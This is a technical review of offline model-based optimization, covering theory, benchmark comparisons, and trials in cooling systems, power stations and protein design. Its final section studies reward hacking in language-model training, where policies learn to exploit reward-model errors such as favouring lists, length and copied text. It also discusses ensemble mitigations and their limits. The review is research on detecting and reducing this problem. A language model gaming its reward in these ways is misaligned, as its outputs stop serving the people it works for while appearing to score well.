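*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with earlier proofs that good average accuracy isn't enough to make a model safe to optimize. Some problems are easy to solve with access to the true scores, and a model can learn to predict those scores accurately for almost all options, but no algorithm can solve these problems from a reasonable number of random examples.

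One such problem is to choose ten clinic sites that serve as many districts as possible. A greedy algorithm that can count the districts served by any set of sites repeatedly adds the site that serves the most new districts, and it always achieves at least 65% of the best possible coverage. But when the data contain only random sets of sites and the number of districts each set serves, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed percentage for all problems of this kind. The best choice depends on details that random examples almost never reveal, even when they are enough to predict the coverage of nearly every other set.

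Qian and colleagues propose requiring the model to be accurate only for the options that the optimizer evaluates during its search. In the clinic example, if every prediction the greedy algorithm uses is within 1% of the truth, their formula guarantees 59% of the best possible coverage. With errors of up to 10%, the guarantee drops to 30%, because errors accumulate over the ten choices.

For gradient methods, the slopes have to be accurate. Suppose the task is to minimize a bowl-shaped (convex) function. After $T$ steps of gradient descent on the model, the true value of the average point visited exceeds the minimum by at most

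$$\frac{(G+\zeta)D}{\sqrt T}+\zeta D,$$

where $D$ is the width of the design space, $G$ is the steepest true slope and $\zeta$ is the largest error in the model's slope along the path. With $D=10$, $G=1$, $\zeta=0.01$ and 10,000 steps, the limit is about 0.2. Half of that comes from the slope error and would remain however long the search ran.

These results help explain why it makes sense to train a model against a particular search. COMs focus on the designs that the search will reach and try only to keep the model from overestimating their scores, which is a weaker condition than accuracy. But a model can meet this condition and still lead the search to a mediocre design. A user also cannot check whether the model is accurate along the search path, because that requires the true scores of the designs there.

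### Learning the order of designs

An optimizer needs a model that ranks designs correctly, even if the predicted scores are inaccurate. Suppose two designs have true scores of 9 and 10. A model that predicts 4 and 7 picks the better design, while one that predicts 9.6 and 9.5 picks the worse design despite having much smaller errors.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, therefore train a model to rank designs. Their method, distribution-aware ranking (DAR), mostly compares designs from the top 20% of the data with designs from the rest, and penalizes the model unless it scores the better design higher by a set margin. They prove an upper limit on how often such a model ranks a nearly optimal design below a worse one. They also argue that ranking has stronger guarantees than predicting scores when good and bad designs have similar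 scores and the data aren't too different from the best designs. This argument compares upper limits on the error, so it doesn't prove that ranking always works better.

Lyu and colleagues' upper limit grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the data, and they conclude that offline optimization is fundamentally unreliable when that distance is large. A growing upper limit shows only that the guarantee gets weaker, but the clinic example shows that some offline problems are unsolvable. In their tests on a simple two-dimensional function, models trained with DAR, an earlier ranking method and ordinary regression all made more ranking errors as the comparison included designs further from the data.

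### Which methods lead now

Qian and colleagues' method, uncertainty-aware gradient-guided trajectory learning (UGTL), arranges recorded designs into paths of 64 that lead from poor designs to better ones. Each step goes to a nearby design, preferably in a direction where an ensemble of models predicts improvement. A diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, learns to continue these paths. To propose new designs, it takes the first 32 designs of a real path and a target score above the best in the data, and generates the rest of the path.

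*ROOT* (Dao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses a related approach. It fits many smooth functions to the data, finds low and high points on each, and trains a generator to turn low points into high ones. It then applies the generator to the best recorded designs.

Recent comparisons omit GFP, UTR and the Hopper controller and add TF Bind 10, a version of the DNA task with ten letters. These are the scores for the best of 128 designs. DAR's come from Lyu and colleagues and the others from Qian and colleagues, who followed the same procedure:

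| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Super-conductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recorded design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | 0.551 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary model | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 0.650 |
| CbAS | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.421 | 0.921 | 0.630 | 0.743 |
| MINs | 0.906 | 0.939 | 0.464 | 0.910 | 0.633 | 0.770 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 0.784 |
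| ROOT | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.451 | 0.977 | 0.653 | 0.801 |
| Learning to rank (2025) | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 0.804 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 0.816 |
| DAR | 0.941 | 0.959 | 0.506 | 0.988 | 0.686 | 0.816 |

UGTL had the best average rank, 3.1, among the 25 methods that Qian and colleagues compared. The 2025 ranking method had 4.8, COMs 10.3, ordinary gradient ascent 12.0 and CbAS 16.7. DAR wasn't among the 25, but it had the best average rank, 1.6, in Lyu and colleagues' comparison of seven methods. The top two methods have the same average score, and many of the differences between the top methods are smaller than the variation between runs. Three researchers worked on both papers, and each paper ranks its own method first, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

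COMs are only about 4% behind the leaders on average. Their advantage over ordinary gradient ascent again comes mostly from the Ant task. Without it, COMs average 0.752 and gradient ascent 0.745. A conservative model is therefore most useful when ordinary gradient ascent fails badly, and an offline user may not know in advance whether it will.

Unlike COMs, neither leading method lowers its predictions for unfamiliar designs. UGTL stays near the data by starting from real paths, but DAR runs gradient ascent on its ranking model without a penalty. Lyu and colleagues suggest that high-risk uses may need a method that can decline to propose a design, but leave this to future work. Declining wouldn't improve a method's benchmark score, which counts only the best of the 128 proposals.

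## Trials on real equipment and in the laboratory

Most results so far came from simulators or from learned models used in place of measurements. A few teams have used policies trained on previously recorded data to control real machinery, and some biologists have synthesized the proteins and DNA sequences that a model proposed.

### Cooling a data centre

In 2024, researchers tested an offline policy in two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 units that cool the air with chilled water, and the policy sets each unit's fan speed and water valve. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 10% slower cuts its power use by 27%, but the air supplied to the servers has to stay below 25°C.

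In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 20 months of records from one room and 15 months from another. With one record every five minutes, the two datasets held about 180,000 and 140,000 records, far fewer than the million in a typical D4RL dataset. Conventional controllers had produced all the data from both rooms, so the recorded actions covered a narrow range.

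The policy maximizes the TD3+BC objective, which keeps its actions close to recorded ones, minus an extra penalty for inconsistency between two learned models. One model predicts how the room will change over the next step, and the other predicts the same step backwards in time, so the two predicted changes should be opposites. In a simplified case with a single temperature, if the first predicts a rise of 0.5°C and the second a fall of only 0.2°C, the penalty is $0.3^2=0.09$. The penalty is meant to let the policy depart from recorded actions where the models are consistent, although two models trained on the same records can be consistent and wrong. The reward also falls steeply as the air gets too warm, and the program averages each command with the previous four to avoid sudden changes.

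Before giving any policy control, the team checked what it would have done. The data centre's operator then let the policy run four units per room, later six and finally all of them. The policy sent its commands directly, without a person approving each one. In the early tests, conventional controllers still ran the other units, which limited the harm a bad command could do.

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours, including 14 consecutive days on four air-cooling units. The units' energy use fell from about 4.4% of the servers' use to between 3.4% and 3.7% in one room, and from 6.0% to between 4.9% and 5.2% in the other. This saved 14% to 21% of the units' energy, or about 1% of what the servers consume. The policy used less fan power and slightly more chilled water, which could have shifted some of the energy use to the chillers, but the water pumps' speed and the water temperature stayed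 steady when it took over.

The researchers compared periods with similar server loads instead of switching between controllers at random, so other differences between the periods may have affected the result. The trial is still much better documented than Google's earlier report of a 40% cut in cooling energy. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted that report for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

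The air never exceeded the temperature limit during the 2,000 hours the policy was in control. If breaches happen independently and at a steady rate, this is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one breach every 670 hours, or about one every four weeks. The conventional controllers also stayed below the limit in their own 14-day test, so the trial is evidence of lower energy use without an obvious loss of safety.

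### Advising the operators of coal-fired power stations

An earlier system with the same lead researcher was only advisory. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes its use at four coal-fired power stations in China. Modern units already reach 90% to 94% combustion efficiency, but another half a percentage point would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

The team used one to two years of records from each unit, taken every 20 to 30 seconds while human operators made the decisions. The records covered more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls, and the team condensed the controls into 30 to 50 actions.

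DeepThermal trains its policy partly on rollouts from a learned world model, and it combines rejection with a penalty. It makes small random changes to the input of each simulated step and discards the step if the predictions vary too much. For the remaining steps, it estimates how common the state and action are in the records. If this density $p$ is below a threshold $p_0$, the program reduces the predicted reward $\hat r$ to

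$$\frac{\hat r}{1+\kappa\,(p_0-p)}.$$

The reward is halved when $\kappa=5$ and the density is 0.2 below the threshold. A separate Q-function estimates the future cost of violating limits on load, pressure and temperature, and training pushes the policy to keep that cost below a set level.

In the control room, a screen displayed each control's current value with the recommended value underneath, and showed large differences in red. The operator then made the adjustments and could ignore a recommendation that looked dangerous, so the trials tested the policy and an experienced operator together.

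Each test lasted one to about two hours. In six tests at two of the stations, efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. The team reported safe operation at all four stations, and nitrogen oxide emissions stayed level or fell.

Comparing the highest value with the first exaggerates the gain, for the same reason as the optimizer's curse. If efficiency only fluctuated at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of ten independent readings would average 0.31 points above the true level, which equals the smallest reported gain. Other measurements make it unlikely that the gains were all noise. In one test, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%, and in two others the exhaust gas cooled by 9 to 10°C, as expected from better combustion. But a test of an hour or two on a single afternoon can't show how much coal a station would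 save in a year.

### Deciding which designs to build

Biologists can reject a design before anyone builds it if they know which predictions to trust. *Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put an interval around a new prediction. Suppose a model has predicted the brightness of 99 proteins it was not trained on. If a new protein comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. The new error therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 known errors, and the interval extends that far on each side of the prediction.

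This reasoning fails for a designed protein, because an optimizer selected it for its high prediction. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, correct for this by giving each past error a weight of

$$w(x)=\frac{\tilde p(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the original sampling produces protein $x$ and $\tilde p(x)$ is the probability that the design procedure does. Errors on proteins that the optimizer favours therefore count for more.

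The new design also has a weight, and its error could be any size. If the 99 known proteins each have a weight of 1 and the new design has a weight above 11, the new design has more than a tenth of the total weight. No finite interval can then guarantee 90% coverage, so the method returns an infinite one, which gives a laboratory a clear reason not to rely on the prediction.

This version sets some data aside to measure the errors. When data are too scarce for that, a second version leaves out one protein at a time, retrains the model and recalculates what the optimizer would have proposed. It repeats this for every score the new design might have, though for linear models a shortcut avoids most of the retraining.

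The interval contains the measured value with a probability of at least 90%, for any model and any size of dataset. The proof requires that the original sampling could have produced any protein the optimizer proposes, and that the relation between a protein and its measurement stays the same. To apply the method, users also have to know or estimate both probabilities. The guarantee concerns the measured value, so it would still hold if the instrument always read too high.

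The 90% coverage is also an average over all designs. If a laboratory calculates intervals for 1,000 designs, about 100 may miss the true value, and these could include the ten designs with the highest lower limits. Choosing designs by their intervals is further optimization that the weights don't correct for. Fannjiang and colleagues instead recommend using the intervals to decide how hard to optimize.

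One test of prediction intervals for designed proteins used a complete set of measurements for 8,192 fluorescent proteins, which included the brightness of every possible design. The design procedure chose a protein with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat f(x)}$, where $\hat f(x)$ is the predicted brightness. A protein with a prediction one unit higher is about 7 times as likely to be chosen at $\lambda=2$ and about 400 times as likely at $\lambda=6$. For blue fluorescence, the intervals contained the measured value 90% to 92% of the time. With only 96 training proteins and $\lambda$ at 4 or 6, many intervals covered the entire range of brightness and so gave no information.

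With more data, the intervals helped to set $\lambda$. For red fluorescence, the average prediction kept rising with $\lambda$, but above $\lambda=2$ fewer designs had intervals entirely above the brightness of a natural parent protein, so stronger optimization no longer helped to produce reliably better designs. For blue fluorescence, raising $\lambda$ to 6 was still worthwhile. In a second test, on a viral protein with over 8 million measured variants, almost no designs had infinite intervals up to $\lambda=4$, but more than 17% did at $\lambda=7$.

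Laboratories often use simpler filters. In *Unified all-atom molecule generation with neural fields* (2025), a model generated 10,000 versions of part of an antibody. The researchers kept the 500 that the model had generated most often, sorted them into 190 groups of similar sequences and built one from each group. Confidence scores like this frequency come with no guarantee. According to *Generative machine learning for protein design* (2026), an evaluation of three widely used models found that they were only moderately good at telling successful designs from failures. The review therefore recommends that researchers report how many designs they generated and rejected, as well as how many they tested. If 19 of those 190 antibodies had worked, the success rate would have been 10%, but researchers would still know little about the other 9,810 designs.

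Laboratories that can run several rounds of experiments typically choose designs with a high upper confidence bound instead, as *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) explains.

### Viral shells for gene therapy

Gene therapies often use the shell of a harmless virus, the adeno-associated virus (AAV), to carry a gene into cells. To find better shells, biologists make a *library* of millions of variants and test which ones reach the right tissue. In a common type of library, called NNK, each variant has seven nearly random amino acids inserted into the shell. More than half of these variants are useless because they fail to form a shell with genetic material inside.

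Zhu, Brookes and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal trade-off control in machine learning-based library design*, measured this packaging ability for 8.6 million variants and trained a neural network to predict it. They then designed libraries with the highest average predicted ability for a given level of diversity. They required diversity mainly to leave enough variety for later selection, but it also keeps a new library close to the training data, which came from a nearly random library.

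Zhu and colleagues built two of these libraries. One of them, D2, produced five times as many filled shells as the NNK library. A round of laboratory selection improved the NNK library almost as much, but greatly reduced its diversity. They measured diversity as an effective number of variants, which is lower when a few variants dominate. Five equally common variants count as 5, but only as 1.6 if one of them makes up 90% of the total. The selected NNK library had about 15,000 effective variants, compared with 1.3 million in D2.

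The team then applied both libraries to human brain tissue from epilepsy surgery. After infection, about 38,000 effective variants remained from D2 and 3,500 from the NNK library, although the network had no training data on brain cells. The tests can't show where stronger optimization would have failed, because the team didn't build a third library with a higher average prediction and less diversity.

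### Success and distance from the data

Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, measured how far designs can move from the training data. They studied GB1, a small protein that binds to antibodies, using models trained only on variants with one or two mutations. They used each of eight models to generate 41 designs at each of six distances, from 5 to 50 mutations, almost 2,000 designs in total. They then produced the designs in yeast and tested whether they bound to an antibody.

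Designs with 5 or 10 mutations often succeeded, but the success rate fell sharply beyond that. The team individually retested five designs with 5 to 10 mutations, which all bound better than the natural protein, and five with 20 mutations, which all bound less well. Some networks designed proteins with up to 50 mutations that still appeared to fold but no longer bound. The more complex networks predicted variants with four mutations well, but simpler ones designed better binders, so accuracy on existing data was a poor guide to design performance.

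The experiment also compared cautious and ordinary scores, using 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their predictions agreed near the training data but diverged far from it, where some were implausibly extreme. One ensemble scored each design by the median prediction and another by the 5th percentile, a low estimate that 95% of the networks exceeded. At 5 and 10 mutations, both ensembles produced strong binders about as reliably as the best single models, while single networks of the same type produced few at 10. Since the median worked as well as the low estimate, most of the benefit came from combining networks, not from pessimism. The cautious ensemble did produce the most distant working design, with 20 mutations, but a single weak binder is little evidence that caution helped.

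The improved designs seemed to release the antibody more slowly, but they did not hold it significantly more tightly at equilibrium. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the original experiment had partly measured the speed of release. If so, the models had optimized the instrument's readings rather than the equilibrium binding its users meant to measure, and no penalty for distance from the data would have corrected that.

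Better coverage in the training data can make designs much more reliable. *Systematic multi-trait AAV capsid engineering for efficient gene delivery* describes a training set sampled evenly from the viral shells that can be manufactured. When the researchers designed a library to meet six criteria, 88% of its variants met all six.

Conservative objective models have also been tested in the laboratory. Reddy, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Cell-Type-Specific Promoter Sequences Using Conservative Model-Based Optimization*, used them to design promoters, short DNA sequences that switch a gene on, for particular types of cell. For one type of blood cancer cell, the team found a promoter 76% more specific than the best in their starting data. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from conservative training. The same is true of more recent successes such as *SeedProteo*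 (2025), a generative model whose designs bound tightly to their targets in laboratory tests added in February 2026.

### Why direct comparisons are rare

Zhan and colleagues could not test rival methods in the commercial data centre because none came with a strong enough assurance of safety. Instead, they built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, set a stricter temperature limit of 22°C, and ran the unit with each method for six hours at each of three server loads. They found that CQL and CCA (an older reinforcement learning method for cooling) saved energy but let the air get too warm, while their own policy stayed within the limit.

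CQL is itself conservative, so this comparison isn't simply evidence for caution. CQL penalises unfamiliar actions, but that doesn't enforce a temperature limit. For example, a low fan speed may be common in the records because it is safe when the servers are nearly idle, and still be too low when they are busy. Checking each action before it is carried out may work better. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a system that first imitated existing control and then corrected unsafe actions before carrying them out. This system had far fewer temperature violations than one that relied on penalties in the reward.

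Such a check needs a limit that someone can write down and a sensor that can detect a breach. Cooling systems have both, and a bad command shows up in the temperature readings soon enough for operators to step in. In the laboratory, a failed protein only takes up one place on a test plate. These trials are therefore good evidence that offline methods can improve narrow, measurable objectives, but weak evidence about tasks where a harmful result might go unnoticed or be impossible to undo.

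*LC-Opt* (2025) proposes testing new cooling controllers in simulation and on a small physical system, then running them in "shadow mode" in a working data centre. In shadow mode, the policy receives live data and its choices are logged, but the existing controller stays in charge. This lets operators catch plainly bad commands at no risk. But the policy encounters only situations that the existing controller has produced, so mistakes that build on one another can appear only once the policy has control.

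## Reward-model ensembles in language-model training

Developers usually train a language model to imitate good responses and then optimize it to produce responses that people prefer. This optimization generates millions of responses, too many for people to judge, so developers train a reward model on a sample of human judgments and use it to score the responses. The language model can then learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, which is known as reward hacking.

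The usual training data, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues explain in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

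A response that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher should win 95% of the time. These win rates depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score for a prompt doesn't change them.

There are two common ways to optimize against these scores. Best-of-N draws $N$ responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, usually with PPO, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The new policy $\pi$ maximizes

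$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the original policy $\pi_0$. A policy that keeps only a tenth of the original's responses, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, or 2.3.

Training a language model against a reward model resembles offline optimization, even though new responses are easy to generate, because nobody observes their true reward and the reward model learns from only a fixed set of comparisons. The problem is closer to designing a protein than to controlling a robot, because a response consists only of the words the policy has written and there is no environment to model.

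### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

Finding the point where more optimization starts to do harm requires the true reward of many responses, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized a language model against each, and scored the results with the gold model.

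The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. In the best-of-N curve, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ determines how quickly that rate falls. If $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d=2.5$, 1.25 above its starting value, and returns to that value at $d=5$. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, so the peak is at about $N=1{,}400$. Gao and colleagues chose the form of this curve from data with $N$ up to 1,000 and then found that it correctly predicted the results up to $N=60{,}000$.

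Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The fall implies that the reward model's errors are larger for unusual responses, since random noise of equal size on every response would inflate the scores without making the choice worse, as in the example with 1,000 options. For instance, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than anyone wants.

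In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence. It only made training settle sooner, much like early stopping, though they warned that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another. A small, well-aimed change can also alter a policy's behaviour substantially while staying within a tight limit.

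New comparisons would correct some of the reward model's errors, as practice does for a robot. If developers retrain the reward model at $k$ evenly spaced points, the fitted curve for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\ln k$, assuming $a$ and $b$ stay the same each time.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the KL limit should depend on the amount of data. They proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

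$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true rewards, $K$ is the KL limit, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The model treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so the data contain no information about a response that appears in no comparison. Since $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, the gain can't exceed the expected lead of the best among them. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. A KL limit above $\ln(1+2pM)$ adds risk without raising the possible gain.

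The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, and the data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted about equally well.

### Five reward models and a cautious score

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used the gold-model design to test whether an ensemble could prevent the decline. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version in which 25% of the labels were deliberately wrong.

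They compared three ways to combine the five scores. This invented example has one response that all five models rate the same and another that a single model greatly overrates:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |

The mean favours B, and the two cautious scores favour A.

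Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization in best-of-$N$ sampling with either cautious score, even at an $N$ of 12,500. Using the ensemble mean did lead to overoptimization when labels were noisy. For reward models with 44 million parameters, all three ensemble scores raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single model.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The cautious scores reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final gold score. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models grew about 2.5-fold during training when the policy was optimized against their mean score, but only about 20% when a variance penalty was added. Under the mean, the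 policy had evidently been moving towards responses that only some of the models overrated. Adding a fifth model to the first four helped little.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. For two of the tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from human preferences. For the third, writing summaries consistent with the source, they learned from labels for whether one text follows from another.

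The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For the largest size, accuracy on the Reddit comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time on both human-preference tasks. Models that shared their pretraining made more of the same mistakes, tending to overrate the same responses.

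An ensemble of five separately pretrained reward models did better than one whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On the Reddit task, responses chosen by best-of-N using the ensemble's mean score beat the original policy's 90% of the time with varied pretraining and 87.3% with varied fine-tuning, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. Using the minimum score generally did worse than using the mean, probably because the largest errors were not confined to one or two models.

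Reinforcement learning exposed errors that no combination of the reward models could correct. On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after training. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. Summaries from policies trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. These changes appeared in the policy trained with the ensemble as well as in those trained with its individual members.

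Some of these habits had a basis in the data. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimization exaggerated that preference. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so there was no obvious reason in the data to favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the policy's answers no longer resembled those in the comparisons, as the straight lines did in the earlier curve example.

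### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that ensembles beat single reward models, but they differ mainly over how much reward hacking remains. Coste and colleagues found less than Eisenstein and colleagues did. Ensemble diversity can't explain the difference, because Coste and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, which Eisenstein and colleagues found less effective than varying the pretraining. The size of the best-of-N search can't explain it either, because a larger search gives more opportunity for hacking, and Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses, compared with 64 in the other study.

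The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both labelled the comparisons and scored the final responses, so the labels were correct by definition apart from random flips. Those flips don't lead all five models to the same false preference, but human judgments can contain consistent patterns that nobody intended to reward.

The measurements also differed. If the gold model gave lists higher scores, a policy that wrote everything as a list would have looked successful. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the responses directly and used two larger models as judges. The judge that had not been trained on the reward models' preference data detected more hacking than the one that had. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence at each penalty weight, while Coste and colleagues mostly stopped after 3,000 steps. No experiment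 has changed these factors one at a time, and neither team's main results relied on human judges.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Suppose five reward models all give a response a score of 5. The models may be accurate, or the response may be worth 2 and every score 3 points too high. The scores are the same either way, so the response's true quality can't be determined from them alone. More generally, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores and the disagreement among the models unchanged.

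They also show how little extra models can help. Let each model's error be the sum of a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u_j$, all independent. For $J$ models whose individual errors have equal variance, the variance of the ensemble's error and the average disagreement are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb E[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

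If the shared and independent parts of each model's error both have a variance of 1, the ensemble's error has a variance of 2 with one model, 1.2 with five and 1.02 with fifty. If the variance of the shared part rises to 9, the error variance for five models rises to 9.2, but their average disagreement remains 0.8, so a penalty on disagreement would not change.

Detecting an error that all the models share takes outside evidence, such as human judgments or an exact test. If the outside judge is imperfect, its mistakes look just like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside judges can solve this problem if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the models' errors. An exact test and a separate language model would more plausibly meet this condition than two closely related language models.

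Discarding responses on which judges disagree can be harmful. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which uses groups of language models to grade responses against written criteria, warns that its filter could remove cases in which only one judge spots a safety problem.

### Newer estimates of uncertainty

Recent work has tried to improve the uncertainty estimates themselves. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three of Coste and colleagues' scores are versions of one formula. Given $K$ scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the cautious score is

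$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

The formula approaches the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when it is very small. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. For response B in the table above, the exact score at $\beta=1$ is 1.2, but the variance penalty gives −1.5, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. The penalty is too large here because the scores include an outlier and don't fit a normal distribution well.

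Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues point out that with five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is 71% of the true variance. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would take about 200 models.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found wide disagreement among ten small scoring layers trained on the same data and attached to one shared language model. The variance of their scores for a response averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. Some of this variance could be harmless, because two models can rank every response identically while their scores differ by a constant. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed these constant differences by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair of responses towards zero. Without such a correction, taking the minimum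 score across the ensemble may just select the model whose scores are shifted lowest.

Developers mainly use uncertainty estimates to penalize or discard responses, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that produce such estimates. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead uses them to adjust how strongly each response influences training. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The paper estimates uncertainty with conformal prediction and reports less reward hacking than standard GRPO on three datasets. As with designed proteins, standard conformal intervals lose their guarantee once optimization changes the distribution of responses, so these experimental results are more informative than the guarantee.

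A single reward model can sometimes replace an ensemble. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copy parts of a network into eight "experts", train them on preferences and merge them by averaging their weights. On a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, the better versions generally achieved higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models. But their gold scores still fell after peaking, even with the KL weight of 0.01 that had worked for Coste and colleagues. The gold model also learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed errors they shared.

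### Pessimism's Paradox

Caution during offline training might also make later reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. A setting $\beta$ controls how strongly DPO keeps the policy near its starting point. They trained policies with $\beta$ values of 0.31, 1 and 2.38, then trained each one further on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three reward models as the reward. They measured true performance by the share of correct answers.

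Sahoo and colleagues computed a damage score by adding up the periods in which the learned reward had grown faster than accuracy. The score was 31 for the least conservative policy, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the most conservative. They conclude that offline conservatism makes a policy easier to corrupt, but the evidence for this is weak.

If $\beta$ had no effect, three damage scores would still come out in increasing order one time in six, so the reported significance level below 5% isn't justified. The damage score is also unstable, because it divides each reward by its starting value. Adding a constant to all the learned rewards would therefore change the damage without changing what the policy learns. If the starting average is near zero, the ratio becomes very large. In the least conservative run, the gap between the two normalized rewards reached about −3 million. The gap was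 negative most of the time, and the damage score counts negative gaps as zero.

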